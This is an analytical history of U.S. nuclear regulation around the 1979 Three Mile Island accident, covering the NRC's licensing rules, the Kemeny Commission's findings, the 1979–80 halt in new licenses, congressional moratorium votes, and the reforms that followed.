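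One of those criteria concerned containment isolation, the automatic closing of the pipes that lead out of the containment building. The 1975 plan called for more than one kind of signal to trigger it. At TMI-2 the building isolated only when the pressure inside exceeded 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, said that if the agency had reviewed the new criteria one by one, it would probably have applied this one to plants like TMI-2. Luckily, the delay had little effect on the releases of radioactive material, which were small, but the NRC had still missed a worthwhile improvement without asking what it would cost.

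### How the rules missed the accident

Even a diligent reviewer with plenty of time could have approved TMI-2 under the existing rules. The Kemeny Commission examined those rules, starting with single-failure analysis. At TMI-2, the main pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, closed valves blocked the backup supply, and the PORV stuck open. The Commission concluded that this was a multiple-failure accident, a kind that applicants did not have to analyze.

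The obvious remedy of making applicants analyze failures in pairs quickly becomes unmanageable, because n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. TMI-2 had at least a thousand valves, which alone make at least 499,500 pairs, before counting pumps, sensors and power supplies. The NRC therefore had a good practical reason for stopping at one failure, though it could have asked for a selection of the more likely combinations.

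An analysis of equipment failures in pairs might also have missed this accident. An engineer could have assumed that the PORV stuck open and one HPI pump failed to start, and could well have found that the remaining pumps kept the core covered. On March 28 the pumps worked, but the operators cut back their flow. To anticipate that, the engineer would have had to ask what the operators would see when the valve stuck and what their training would lead them to do. The NRC had no office that specifically examined how people and machines worked together, and none responsible for studying how a plant's major systems affected one another. The Kemeny Commission found a persistent assumption that engineers could make plants "people-proof". The failure to consider operators' actions seems a more important gap than the one about independent failures.

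The relief valve is the best-known example of what was wrong with the safety-related label. Equipment without the label did not need a licensing review, and it did not have to meet the NRC's design criteria, be testable or have a backup. The NRC ordinarily did not inspect it. There were no precise criteria for which items got the label. The utility made the initial decision, and the NRC approved it.

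At TMI-2, the PORV and the block valve behind it were supposed to prevent a loss-of-coolant accident through the pipe they shared. Neither was classified as safety-related, so both were exempt from the strict rules for equipment that prevents such accidents. The PORV was exempt because the block valve could stop a leak if the PORV stuck open, and the block valve was exempt because it wasn't needed if the PORV closed properly. Each exemption was reasonable only if the other valve worked, and neither the utility nor the NRC had to establish that either one did.

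The argument about the block valve also depended on a person, because the valve did not close by itself. Somebody in the control room had to realize that the PORV was open and then shut the block valve. The indicator that misled the operators was therefore part of the plant's protection, however the valves were labeled. The Commission wanted to replace the two-category label with a scale of priorities, so that equipment would get attention in proportion to its importance for the safety of the whole plant. This would have avoided the circular argument, because a reviewer would have had to place each valve on the scale, but someone would still have had to judge its importance.

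The idea of a design-basis accident also affected which instruments operators had. As early as 1975 the NRC considered requiring more instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade association, opposed the requirement, partly because the instruments would cover "Class 9" accidents, the regulators' term for those more severe than the design basis. The objection was consistent with the rules, since a plant did not have to withstand a Class 9 accident to get a license, but operators would need the instruments most during such an accident. The industry's opposition delayed the change. On March 28 the control room could not display the full range of temperatures from the sensors in the core, which added to the confusion when the operators tried to bring the pressure down rapidly.

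A utility could follow all these rules, sincerely believe that its plant was safe, and have little reason to do more. The Kemeny Commission thought that some of the regulations, combined with the way state regulators set electricity prices, may have discouraged utilities and their suppliers from proposing improvements. It did not explain how, but presumably a utility found it easier to charge customers for a change the NRC had ordered than for one it had volunteered.

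The NRC also confused compliance with safety, and continued to do so after the accident. On April 5, 1979, it told every utility with a Babcock and Wilcox reactor that if HPI started while the main coolant pumps were running, operators must keep at least two of those pumps running. On July 26 it ordered operators to shut the pumps down instead. In August its investigators listed the TMI operators' failure to stop their pumps sooner as a potential violation. Engineers had learned more since April, and the NRC was right to change the instruction. But the reversal makes it hard to treat obedience to the current instruction as proof of safe operation, and harder still to fault the operators for leaving the pumps running in March.

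### What the NRC could say in its defense

The NRC's investigators had reached what the Kemeny Commission called an "unequivocal conclusion" that there would have been no accident if the operators had followed their procedures for a loss of coolant. The equipment probably could have survived this leak, as the Commission largely accepted, and in that respect the licensing review had done its job. But the NRC had also assumed when it licensed the plant that the operators would know which kind of accident they were facing. For more than two hours they did not recognize that they were losing coolant, so they did not think the procedure applied. The Commission added that the procedure was itself inconsistent and misleading.

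Joseph Hendrie, the NRC's chairman, told a congressional committee that the agency had not imposed stricter emergency planning on plants already in operation because it had to balance costs against safety. The principle is sound, because a regulator that ignores costs will waste money that could have bought more safety elsewhere, but it is a good defense only if someone has worked out the balance. The committee found that upgrading the plans would not have been a significant burden. The Kemeny Commission's broader complaint was that the NRC usually did not systematically review, plant by plant, which new requirements were worth applying to older plants.

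The NRC also acted within the law when it licensed TMI-2. The Supreme Court had accepted in 1961 that the definitive safety finding could wait for the operating license, and courts had generally deferred to the regulators' choice of procedures since then. The Kemeny Commission objected to what the licensing rules left out.

The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) appeared in October, the same month as the Commission's report, and suggested changes in "several fundamental aspects of basic safety policy". It came from the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which had licensed the plant. By suggesting these changes, the office conceded much of the argument about the rules, without necessarily agreeing that a bias toward the industry had produced them.

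### Was the NRC still promoting nuclear power?

The Commission thought the NRC was biased toward the industry. It quoted a serving NRC commissioner who said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". It also reported that some of the AEC's old promotional philosophy persisted among key officials below the top level, and that the NRC had sometimes erred on the side of the industry's convenience.

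The quotation is striking because it came from inside the agency, but it is the opinion of one commissioner out of five. The agency's decisions are better evidence. The NRC delayed the instruments after the industry objected, reduced fines to avoid hardship, and exempted operating plants from emergency planning requirements that they could have met cheaply. These decisions all favored the industry, but an overworked agency with no wish to promote anything might have made the same ones, because leaving a plant alone was easier each time.

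The evidence therefore seems stronger that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing than that it was promoting nuclear power. The structure of the work can explain most of what the Commission found, because applicants wanted prompt answers while generic safety issues could always be put off. New people might have cured the problem if it lay in the outlook of staff who had come over from the AEC, but if it came from the pressure of applications, new people in the same jobs would probably have come to behave much like the old ones. The Commission's overall verdict covered both possibilities, holding that the NRC could not provide an acceptable level of safety with its "present organization, staff, and attitudes". Of the three, attitudes are the hardest to prove from documents.

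### How much one plant can show

The Kemeny Commission looked closely at only one plant, but its members wrote in the preface to *The President's Commission On The Accident At TMI* that their study of the NRC had given them "at least some idea" of the standards the agency applied across the industry.

One plant is enough to show that the licensing rules could let a dangerous gap through, because the same rules applied to every applicant. Each did a single-failure analysis, and any of them could get a license while a generic issue stayed open. One plant is weaker evidence about matters that could vary from plant to plant. TMI-2 was in limbo, but the Commission's finding does not include how many other plants were, or for how long. Another utility might have classified its relief valve differently. For its conclusions about inspection, the Commission could also rely on the survey and the audits,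 which covered more than one plant.

The Commission's findings are also subject to selection bias, since it studied TMI-2 because the reactor had failed. The NRC and its predecessor had licensed some 70 other reactors in much the same way, and none had suffered an accident on this scale. An equally thorough investigation of a plant with a clean record would probably have found open items and superficial inspections there too. The Commission could therefore show how the licensing system had failed to prevent this accident, but not how often such faults lead to accidents, which one would need to know to judge how bad the system was.

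### Too many rules, or too few?

The Kemeny Commission warned that a vast body of regulations could distract people from safety, but it also recommended more requirements. In *Commission Recommendations*, it proposed that the agency accredit the institutions that train operators and require candidates for a license to graduate from them. It also proposed that the agency explain how it traded safety against cost, with a presumption in favor of any safety improvement that costs did not clearly outweigh.

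This is less of a contradiction than it looks. The NRC had many rules about equipment and few about the people who ran it, so the Commission could consistently think that there were too many of one kind and too few of the other. A requirement that operators understand how a reactor works is also less likely than most to produce empty compliance, because someone who has really met it can cope with events that the rule-writers did not think of. (An accreditation system can of course decay into paperwork as well.)

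The presumption in favor of safety changes is harder to reconcile with the warning. Costs and benefits are often uncertain, and the presumption would add a requirement in every uncertain case. Each requirement might be sensible on its own, but over the years the regulations would multiply, and people would be more likely to mistake compliance for safety. The Commission did propose a review to remove responsibilities unrelated to safety, but that review would leave the accumulated safety rules in place.

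Devanney goes further and reads the passage on regulations as a finding that the rules were counterproductive. He complains that the Commission responded by rearranging the NRC's organization chart, which does not change a bureaucracy's incentives. He is right that replacing five commissioners with a single administrator would not by itself improve the rules. He and the Commission agree that the rules worked badly, but he wants the NRC's incentives to reflect society's need for cheap electricity at a tolerable risk, whereas the Commission thought the agency already gave too much weight to the industry's convenience.

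The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC had no overall system for measuring and improving the quality of its safety regulations, so the agency could count the rules a plant had met but could not easily tell which ones mattered for safety. With such a system, it could have added the missing requirements on training and dropped rules that took up inspectors' time without making plants safer.

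## The halt in new licenses, 1979 to 1980

After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC issued no operating license of any kind for 11 months and no full-power license for nearly 17 months. No law or presidential order required this halt. Both houses of Congress voted against a moratorium on construction permits, and the Kemeny Commission fell one vote short of recommending one.

The NRC could easily keep new plants from starting up because it only had to not act on their applications. To shut a running plant, however, it had to act against an existing license. This difference probably explains much of what the halt covered and what it left out.

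### From a slowdown to a policy

In the first months, the halt resulted largely from a shortage of staff. The Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation had to reassign reviewers to deal with the damaged reactor and work out what other plants should change, so applications stalled without any formal decision to stop them.

In October the five commissioners announced a formal policy that only they could approve a new construction permit or operating license. In November they suspended the rule that had let a hearing board's approval take effect before they reviewed it. A Houston man, in a letter of protest to Harold Denton, who ran the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, dated the decision to stop processing applications to November 5. The Kemeny Commission had just criticized the commissioners for delegating most of their licensing decisions, which they took back under the new policy.

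The commissioners did not think anyone could compel them to halt licensing. In July, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had asked them to stop because of a federal appeals court's ruling on nuclear waste. In the chairman's answer, also dated November 5, the NRC (1979) denied that the ruling required it to stop. The agency therefore refused to halt licensing over waste at about the time it formally did so over the accident.

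The industry's trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum (1979), objected the next day. It estimated that each delayed reactor cost some $2 million a week in interest alone, and asked the NRC to publish a schedule for settling the issues the Kemeny report had raised. The estimate came from an interested party, but it is plausible. It amounts to about $104 million a year, or 10 percent interest on a plant that cost a little over $1 billion. A six-month delay would cost the owner of each finished reactor about $52 million, which the owner would try to recover from customers.

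President Carter gave his view on December 7. In his *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island Remarks Announcing Actions* (1979), he endorsed the pause and urged the NRC to finish its work "in no event later than 6 months from today". He rejected a lengthy moratorium, mostly because of oil. The crisis in Iran had shown how much the country depended on imports, and he said that one nuclear plant could displace 35,000 barrels a day. (That figure assumes the plant replaces oil-fired power, and many utilities burned coal.)

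Carter could only urge, because the NRC was an independent agency that made its own licensing decisions. He did have some say over who led it, and he asked John Ahearne, one of the commissioners, to serve as chairman until Carter could appoint someone from outside the agency.

### What kept running

The halt did not apply to plants that already had operating licenses. *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, an annual report for 1979, reviews 67 licensed plants and mentions a suspension only for TMI-2. The NRC suspended TMI-2's authority to operate on July 20, nearly four months after the accident. The delay made no practical difference, since nobody could have run the reactor, but it shows how slowly the agency acted against an existing license when it saw no urgent need.

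The NRC could act fast when it saw a specific defect. Two weeks before the accident, it had ordered five reactors to shut because engineers had miscalculated how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. After the accident, the reactors most obviously at risk of similar problems were the others that Babcock and Wilcox had built. Besides the two at Three Mile Island, seven had operating licenses, including Davis-Besse.

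In late April the utilities that owned these seven reactors agreed to shut them down, or keep them shut down, while they made changes, and in May the NRC confirmed the agreements in formal orders. The utilities set each reactor to shut down automatically when the turbine or the main feedwater failed, improved the backup water supply to the steam generators and retrained their operators. The NRC gave the plants permission to restart one by one, the last by early July. The reactors most like TMI-2 were therefore out of service for weeks, while new plants of quite different designs waited a year or more for licenses.

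One group wanted the NRC to go much further. On March 29, the day after the accident, William Lochstet of the Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power, a Pennsylvania group, petitioned the agency to suspend the license of every pressurized water reactor in the country. He argued, reasonably, that the calculations behind TMI-2's license were wrong, because some of its fuel had melted in an accident milder than the large pipe break that every plant had to be shown by calculation to withstand. Every other pressurized water reactor had been licensed on the basis of similar calculations.

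Lochstet was right that the fuel had melted, though no one had established this when he wrote. His argument is weaker when he infers from the outcome that the utility's calculations were wrong, because the emergency pumps might well have performed as calculated if the operators had left them alone. But a license is meant to show that a plant is safe with people running it, and the calculations for other plants also left out the operators.

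The NRC acknowledged the petition on November 23, almost eight months later. Denton (1979), in *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)*, told Lochstet that the agency would treat the petition under section 2.206 of its regulations and inform him of a decision "within a reasonable time". That section lets anyone ask the NRC to act against a license, but the request does not suspend the license or entitle the petitioner to a hearing. The plants kept running while Lochstet waited, and the NRC never ordered the general suspension he had requested.

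Leaving the plants on was defensible, because they supplied a good deal of electricity and the NRC could send their operators new instructions within days. But running reactors posed nearly all the immediate danger. The NRC had issued four full-power licenses in 1977 and four in 1978. Assuming that pace would have continued, a one-year halt kept about four reactors from joining the roughly 70 already running. If new plants were about as dangerous as old ones, the halt reduced the country's exposure to a reactor accident that year by roughly 5 percent.

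The better argument for the halt is that it freed the NRC's staff from the pressure of applications for a while. Carter gave a similar reason when he said the NRC would pause "in order to devote its full attention to putting its own house in order". The halt also gave the NRC time to decide what to require of new plants before they started up.

### Why no moratorium became law

Congress considered a moratorium long before the Kemeny Commission reported. In May 1979 the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 to halt construction permits for six months, according to *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants* (1979) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Edward Markey of Massachusetts sponsored the measure as an amendment to the NRC's funding bill, and the committee's chairman, Morris Udall, opposed it. The committee also voted to keep new reactors from operating until the federal government had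 approved an emergency plan for the surrounding area. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill said he would be "very surprised" if the moratorium did not pass.

The Senate voted first, on July 17, rejecting an amendment by Gary Hart and Edward Kennedy that would have stopped new construction permits for six months from January 1980. The amendment's supporters wanted to give the Kemeny Commission time to investigate, and the Carter administration opposed it. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that grades members of Congress on their votes, recorded 57 votes against. Its page on the vote, *Nuclear Power* (1979), lists 34 votes in favor in one place and 35 in another.

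In October the Kemeny Commission debated three versions of a temporary halt. Eight of its 12 members voted for at least one of them, but no version got the seven votes it needed. *Supplemental Views* (Kemeny, 1979) includes the text that came closest. It would have stopped new construction permits until the investigations were complete and the President and Congress had had "an adequate opportunity" to consider the recommendations. Six members voted for it, four against, and two abstained.

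Two members who wanted some kind of halt therefore did not vote for this one, and either could have passed it by doing so. Kemeny wrote that the members could not agree on the criteria for a halt. A halt needs a condition for ending it, and a member could want a halt but object to that condition. The six-vote version would have ended once people had considered the reports, even if nobody had fixed anything. A member who wanted the reforms in place first might have thought that too weak, while one who worried about an open-ended delay might have thought "adequate opportunity" too vague. Kemeny voted for this version and for a stronger one, which got only four votes.

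The members did agree unanimously on a case-by-case alternative. Before issuing any new construction permit or operating license, the NRC was to decide which of the new safety improvements the plant needed. It was also to review whether the utility was competent to run the plant and trained its operators adequately, and to make the license depend on approved state and local emergency plans. This was stricter than the failed halt in one way, because it covered plants about to load fuel. Its weakness was that it relied on the judgment of the NRC, which, according to the same report, could not provide an acceptable level of safety as it stood.

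Udall had come to share this objection by the end of October. At a hearing on the Commission's report, he said that without a moratorium "there will be a tendency to use Band-Aids where surgery is required", and that he now wanted at least a conditional one. Hart was also troubled that the Commission had not recommended a delay. The Harvard Crimson's *Key Legislators Criticize Nuclear Panel's Findings* also reports an Associated Press and NBC News poll in which a majority of Americans favored halting construction until someone could assure the public's safety.

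The full House rejected Markey's six-month moratorium on November 29 by 254 votes to 135, despite O'Neill's prediction. The NRC had already stopped issuing permits on its own, so the vote should not be read as support for carrying on as before. A member who approved of the NRC's pause could still vote no, on the ground that the agency was better placed to decide when to end it. Even the League of Conservation Voters, which considered this the year's most important nuclear vote, called the amendment partly symbolic in *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979). The administration again opposed the amendment, and American hostages had been held in Tehran for more than three weeks, which made any limit on domestic energy harder to defend.

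The amendment also did not apply to plants already under construction, and the League estimated that it would have affected six to eight plants at most. In May Markey had named six reactors whose permits his moratorium would delay: two at Pebble Springs in Oregon, two at Palo Verde in Arizona, one at Pilgrim in Massachusetts and one at Allens Creek in Texas. Their owners canceled all six between 1979 and 1982, before any had received a construction permit, so a six-month delay would have made very little difference.

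### How the pause ended

On December 10, three days after Carter's statement, the NRC's staff finished a draft of the TMI Action Plan, the program of requirements prompted by the accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards understood one of the plan's main purposes to be setting criteria for ending the pause. So the NRC's own staff took up the question that had divided the Kemeny Commission, and they could answer it with a list of requirements for plants.

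The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote to Ahearne on December 11 about licensing the next six to twelve reactors on an interim basis. It described the risk as comparable to, or less than, that of many other technologies, but added that the country wanted a higher level of safety from nuclear power and was willing to pay for it. With both views, the committee could support licensing a few plants now and ask for improvements later, but those improvements would then depend on enforcement.

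The NRC ended the pause in stages. On February 29, 1980, it licensed the Tennessee Valley Authority to load fuel into the first reactor at its Sequoyah plant in Tennessee and run tests at up to 5 percent of full power. This limit was cautious because a core that has run only at 5 percent produces roughly a twentieth of the usual decay heat after it shuts down, so operators who miss a leak have much longer to find it. Davis-Besse had escaped damage in 1977 partly for the same reason.

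Twelve weeks had passed since Carter's statement, so the NRC met his deadline if a license for low-power tests counts. The first full-power license came about 11 weeks after the deadline, in August 1980, and went to the second reactor at North Anna, in Virginia. Sequoyah received its full-power license in September. Both full-power licenses carried conditions drawn from the Action Plan.

Construction permits did not recover. In an April 1980 status report, the NRC forecast three operating licenses by the end of September and six in the following year, but it did not expect to finish reviewing a single construction permit application in that time. The agency kept many staff on safety work after the pause, which slowed the remaining reviews, and fewer and fewer applicants still wanted to build.

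### Why Unit 1 stayed shut until 1985

Three Mile Island's other reactor, Unit 1, was shut down for refueling on the day of the accident and was undamaged, but it did not run again until October 1985. It was also a Babcock and Wilcox reactor, and could have restarted with the other seven in the summer of 1979 if the design had been the only concern.

The NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay closed in July 1979, and in August it ruled that a hearing board must examine the case before any restart. It also cited doubts about whether Metropolitan Edison's management could run the plant, weaknesses in the emergency plans, and the possible effects of cleaning up the wrecked reactor next door. Most of these concerns were about the owner and the site, so new equipment or instructions could not resolve them.

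A hearing also gave the plant's opponents a place to contest the restart, and they kept gaining evidence against the company. In 1981, after the board had largely decided in the company's favor, it emerged that operators had cheated on their licensing examinations, and the board had to reopen the case. That November, workers found that corrosion had damaged thousands of tubes in the steam generators, so the plant could not have run for some time even with permission. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others over faked leak measurements at TMI-2 before the accident.

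People Against Nuclear Energy, a residents' group, argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm a restart would do to people who had lived through the accident. A federal appeals court agreed in 1982. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in 1983, holding that the law on environmental reviews did not cover harm caused by fear of a risk. In a non-binding referendum in May 1982, voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one.

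The NRC voted 4 to 1 to allow the restart in May 1985. Opponents went back to court and delayed the restart until October, when the Supreme Court refused to block it. Unit 1 had been out of service for more than six and a half years, much longer than the licensing halt. The commissioners could end the halt whenever they were satisfied, because it was their own policy. In the Unit 1 case they had promised a hearing, and each new disclosure about the company gave its opponents a reason to ask for more hearings.

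It is hard to say how much this delay improved safety. The cheating and the faked measurements were serious, and a quicker process might have missed some of them. But the tube repairs would have kept the plant shut for part of the time anyway, and some of the remaining delay came from litigation over questions that had little to do with the reactor's safety.

### The collapse in reactor orders

Reactor orders in the United States had nearly stopped before the accident, although people often describe it as the event that ended reactor building. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only four in 1975, three in 1976, four in 1977 and two in 1978, and then none for about three decades. The NRC noted in a letter from the period that it had received no new applications for construction permits since 1978.

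The table below gives the later steps by year. The permits and licenses come from the NRC's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. The cancellations are counted from the NRC's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, which lists only reactors whose applications the agency had formally accepted for review.

| Year | Construction permits | Full-power operating licenses | Reactors canceled |
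|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 23 | 15 | 6 |
| 1975 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 1976 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 1977 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| 1978 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| 1979 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1980 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1982 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| 1983 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1984 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Utilities ordered so few reactors after 1974 that construction permits would have dried up within a few years whatever the NRC did. A permit came years after an order, so the 15 permits issued in 1977 and the 13 issued in 1978 went mostly to reactors ordered before the slump. The column of permits is therefore misleading by itself, because its fall to zero after the accident looks like the result of the halt.

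The accident may have had more effect on cancellations. Utilities canceled 28 reactors in the five years before 1979 and 52 in the five years after it. Only 5 of the earlier 28 already had construction permits, compared with 27 of the later 52, and a halt in new permits cannot have stopped those 27. The NRC's new requirements may have made some of them too expensive to finish, but demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were very high, and construction costs had been rising for years. The figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but the halt itself was probably a minor one, since it ended in 1980 and utilities canceled more reactors in 1982 than in any other year.

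Most plants already well under construction went ahead despite the halt. The NRC issued 47 full-power licenses from 1980 through 1989, and the number of operable reactors rose by more than half, from 69 in 1979 to 111 in 1989.

### Wider shutdowns in Japan and at Boeing

Other regulators have responded to accidents by stopping machines already in use. Japan had 54 commercial reactors when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The law required each reactor to shut down for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident the government and local authorities would not let reactors restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted that summer and ran for a little over a year, but no other reactor restarted until August 2015, under a new regulator and new standards. Because the reactors were already shutting down for routine inspections, Japan could close its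 whole fleet without revoking all the licenses.

Aviation regulators grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes within five months had killed 346 people. The grounding lasted about 20 months in the United States, while airlines went on flying other types of aircraft. Boeing had to redesign flight-control software and get regulators in several countries to approve it. The nearest American parallel in 1979 is the shutdown of the seven Babcock and Wilcox reactors. Their design had also produced the same dangerous sequence twice, at Davis-Besse and then at TMI-2. But the NRC accepted new instructions, retraining and some equipment changes as enough for a restart, and the shutdown lasted about ten weeks.

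## What the regulator changed, and what it refused to change

The full-power licenses that ended the halt carried conditions from the TMI Action Plan, but the plan itself, a staff report numbered NUREG-0660, had no legal force. The regulator could compel a utility to carry out its measures only through a regulation, an order or a license condition.

### From findings to orders

In July 1979, before the Kemeny Commission had reported, an NRC staff task force under Roger Mattson published *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (NUREG-0578). It made 23 recommendations that the staff thought plants could carry out quickly, most about equipment and a few about how utilities ran their control rooms. The task force left the larger questions for its final report in October, which discussed general goals for design, operations and regulation and put specific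 recommendations in an appendix.

In September the NRC told the owners of operating reactors to commit to the short-term items. In a letter of October 30, Harold Denton explained what would satisfy each one. The Kemeny Commission reported the same day, so its report did not influence the first round of requirements. Utilities had to finish the most urgent items by January 1, 1980, and on January 2 the NRC issued orders to those that had not, giving most of them until the end of the month.

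The Action Plan came out in May 1980, with a revision in August. It combined the investigations' recommendations into one program covering plant operations, siting and design, emergency preparedness and the NRC's own organization. Some items required utilities to install equipment, while others required only a study by the NRC. One item concerned a display that would warn operators when part of a safety system was out of service. Such a display might have revealed the two valves that someone had left closed at TMI-2, but according to the NRC's *Task I.D*, the plan called only for a study of whether plants without one needed it.

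Utilities could not easily tell from all this what they had to do and when. On September 5, 1980, the staff sent out a draft clarification, and in the week of September 22 it held four regional meetings to explain the requirements and hear comments. It then revised the requirements. The NRC's *Post TMI-Requirements*, a letter sent at the end of October and published as NUREG-0737, put all the items the commissioners had approved so far into one document. It listed them separately for operating reactors and for plants awaiting an operating license, with schedules.

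The entries were specific. For one of the new accident instruments, NUREG-0737 let operating plants install the equipment first and had the NRC review it afterwards, which was quick but meant the utility risked having to do the work twice. A plant that expected its license after January 1, 1982, had to submit the design at least six months before it planned to operate. The entry also required the plant to change its technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of a license. A utility that then ignored the instrument would be violating its license rather than just disregarding a letter.

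For the remaining items, the NRC turned many utilities' promises into formal orders, some as late as March 1983. For new plants, the commissioners issued a policy statement in June 1980 telling hearing boards to judge applications against the existing regulations plus a list of post-accident requirements. At first, interveners could not argue that a plant needed more than the list required. The commissioners dropped that restriction in December, after several plants had received licenses.

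### What happened to the relief valve

Everyone agreed that the misleading indicator for the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) should be fixed. In July 1979, NUREG-0578 recommended that every plant give its operators a direct indication of whether the valve was open, not just of the signal sent to it. Denton's October letter supplied the details, and the deadline was January 1, 1980, nine months after the accident.

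A utility could meet the requirement by detecting either the valve's position or the flow in the pipe downstream. Some utilities fitted switches operated by the valve's movement, while others clamped acoustic sensors to the pipe to pick up the vibration of escaping steam. The requirement then entered the Action Plan as item II.D.3. The NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* covers the item in one sentence, which states that NUREG-0737 clarified it and that the agency issued requirements. For plants already running, the clarification came ten months after the deadline.

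This overlap caused some confusion in the hearings on restarting Unit 1. An intervener noticed that the September 1980 wording differed from that in the staff's evaluation of the plant, and asked whether any backup means of telling the valve's position met safety-grade standards, including earthquake resistance. The NRC staff replied that the evaluation had quoted the letter of October 30, 1979. The NRC had made the short-term items a condition of restart, so Unit 1 had a direct indicator of the valve's position when it restarted in 1985.

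The NRC fixed the indicator within a year, but the question of how far a plant should rely on the valve itself stayed open for eleven. The Kemeny Commission had objected that neither the PORV nor the block valve behind it counted as safety-related. The NRC made the reliability of the two valves a generic issue, which left the question open in just the way the Commission had complained about. In June 1990 it asked utilities to bring both valves into their quality assurance programs and to improve maintenance and testing, but it still did not require existing plants to replace them with safety-grade valves.

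### Operators, procedures and control rooms

Before the accident, a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still get an operator's license. In March 1980 Denton raised the overall pass mark from 70 to 80 percent and required at least 70 percent in every section. The NRC also added questions on heat transfer and fluid flow, subjects an operator must understand to recognize that water in the loop is boiling.

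From January 1980 each operating plant also had to have a shift technical advisor on duty. This was someone with a degree in engineering or science, or equivalent training, who did not work the controls and could therefore think about what the plant was doing. The NRC still did not require operators themselves to have degrees. It considered requiring them of senior operators during the 1980s and gave up the idea in 1989, partly because it would have blocked promotion for experienced people without one. (At Davis-Besse in 1977, the man who found the open valve would not have qualified.)

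Simulators improved slowly. The NRC had not required a plant to have its own simulator, and operators from many utilities trained on a vendor's machine that might differ from their control room. Under a rule issued in 1987, candidates for an operator's license had to take a test on a simulator that closely matched their own plant or on another that the NRC had approved. Utilities had until 1991 to comply, twelve years after the accident.

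The most important control-room reform was probably the change in emergency procedures. Under the old event-based procedures, an operator had to identify the accident, such as a leak in the primary loop or a broken steam line, and then follow the instructions for it. The operators at TMI-2 had failed to identify the accident correctly. The new procedures are symptom-based, so the operator acts on a few measurements that show whether the core is being cooled, before anyone has worked out the cause.

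The main symptom is subcooling, the margin between the temperature of the water and its boiling point. At 2,200 pounds per square inch, close to normal pressure in the loop, water boils at about 650 degrees Fahrenheit, so water at 600 degrees has a margin of 50 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds, the boiling point falls to about 577 degrees and the same water starts to boil. The short-term items required a meter that calculated this margin continuously. When the margin disappears, the operator starts high-pressure injection (HPI) and keeps it on, however full the pressurizer looks. He can cut it back when the margin returns and the other readings are stable. This is better than the unconditional instruction to leave HPI running, which had proved dangerous at another plant within months.

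Symptom-based procedures depend on the reactor vendors' calculations of how a reactor would behave in accidents, most of which have never happened. The NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures* describes how the agency checked the vendors' methods by running its own analyses of selected disturbances with the best computer codes available. The check was worthwhile because, before Three Mile Island, Babcock and Wilcox's engineers had misjudged how a reactor would behave in an accident. Utilities then had to turn general guidelines for each type of reactor into procedures for their own plants, and the NRC did not set out the full requirement until December 1982.

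The same set of requirements covered the control rooms. Each utility had to survey its own with the help of human factors specialists, list the faults, and either correct them or justify leaving them. Many corrections were cheap, such as new labels or colored lines that grouped the controls for one system. Utilities also had to install a safety parameter display, a screen that shows the most important readings in one place. The NRC later published the staff's reasons for its judgments on these displays but added no requirements.

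### Emergency plans

Before the accident, a utility had to plan to protect people in a small area around its plant, which at Three Mile Island had a radius of two miles. States could submit their own plans for NRC approval but did not have to, and Pennsylvania had no approved plan. When officials began discussing evacuations out to 10 or 20 miles, the counties had to write plans for them over a weekend.

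Carter gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) the lead on planning outside plant boundaries and gave it until June 1980 to review the plans of every state with an operating reactor. The NRC's new rule took effect in November. It set up a zone extending about 10 miles from each plant, where people might have to shelter or leave, and another extending about 50 miles, where officials might have to keep contaminated milk and crops off the market. Utilities had to be able to alert everyone in the inner zone within about 15 minutes, and both utilities and local authorities had to hold regular exercises. No new plant could go above 5 percent of full power until the NRC, relying on FEMA's findings for the off-site plans, had concluded that the arrangements would protect the public.

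The NRC extended the radius of emergency planning around reactors from two miles to 10, which increased the area covered 25-fold. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed the 10-mile zone, along with a 50-mile zone for protecting food and water, in December 1978, three months before the accident. The proposal might have waited years, but after the accident the NRC made both zones a condition for a license.

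The rule also gave local governments a way to stop a plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that the area around the nearly finished Shoreham reactor could not be safely evacuated and refused to take part in a plan, and New York State backed the county. In 1987 the NRC changed the rule so that it could accept a utility's own plan, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency whatever they had said before. That assumption is reasonable, but it gives much less assurance than a plan that officials have approved and practiced. Shoreham's owner had by then lost several years, and in 1989 it agreed to close the plant, which had never run commercially.

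### Learning from running plants

In 1979 the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data, separate from the licensing staff, to look for patterns in reports from utilities. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson. The agency had received his analysis of small leaks in 1977 but had not shared it. From 1984 a new rule also required utilities to describe operators' actions that had affected an event. Under that rule, a report on the Davis-Besse incident would have had to mention that the operators had cut back high-pressure injection.

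The NRC closed the office in 1999 and divided its work among others. That may have been efficient, but the office had existed so that people who weren't responsible for issuing licenses would read the reports.

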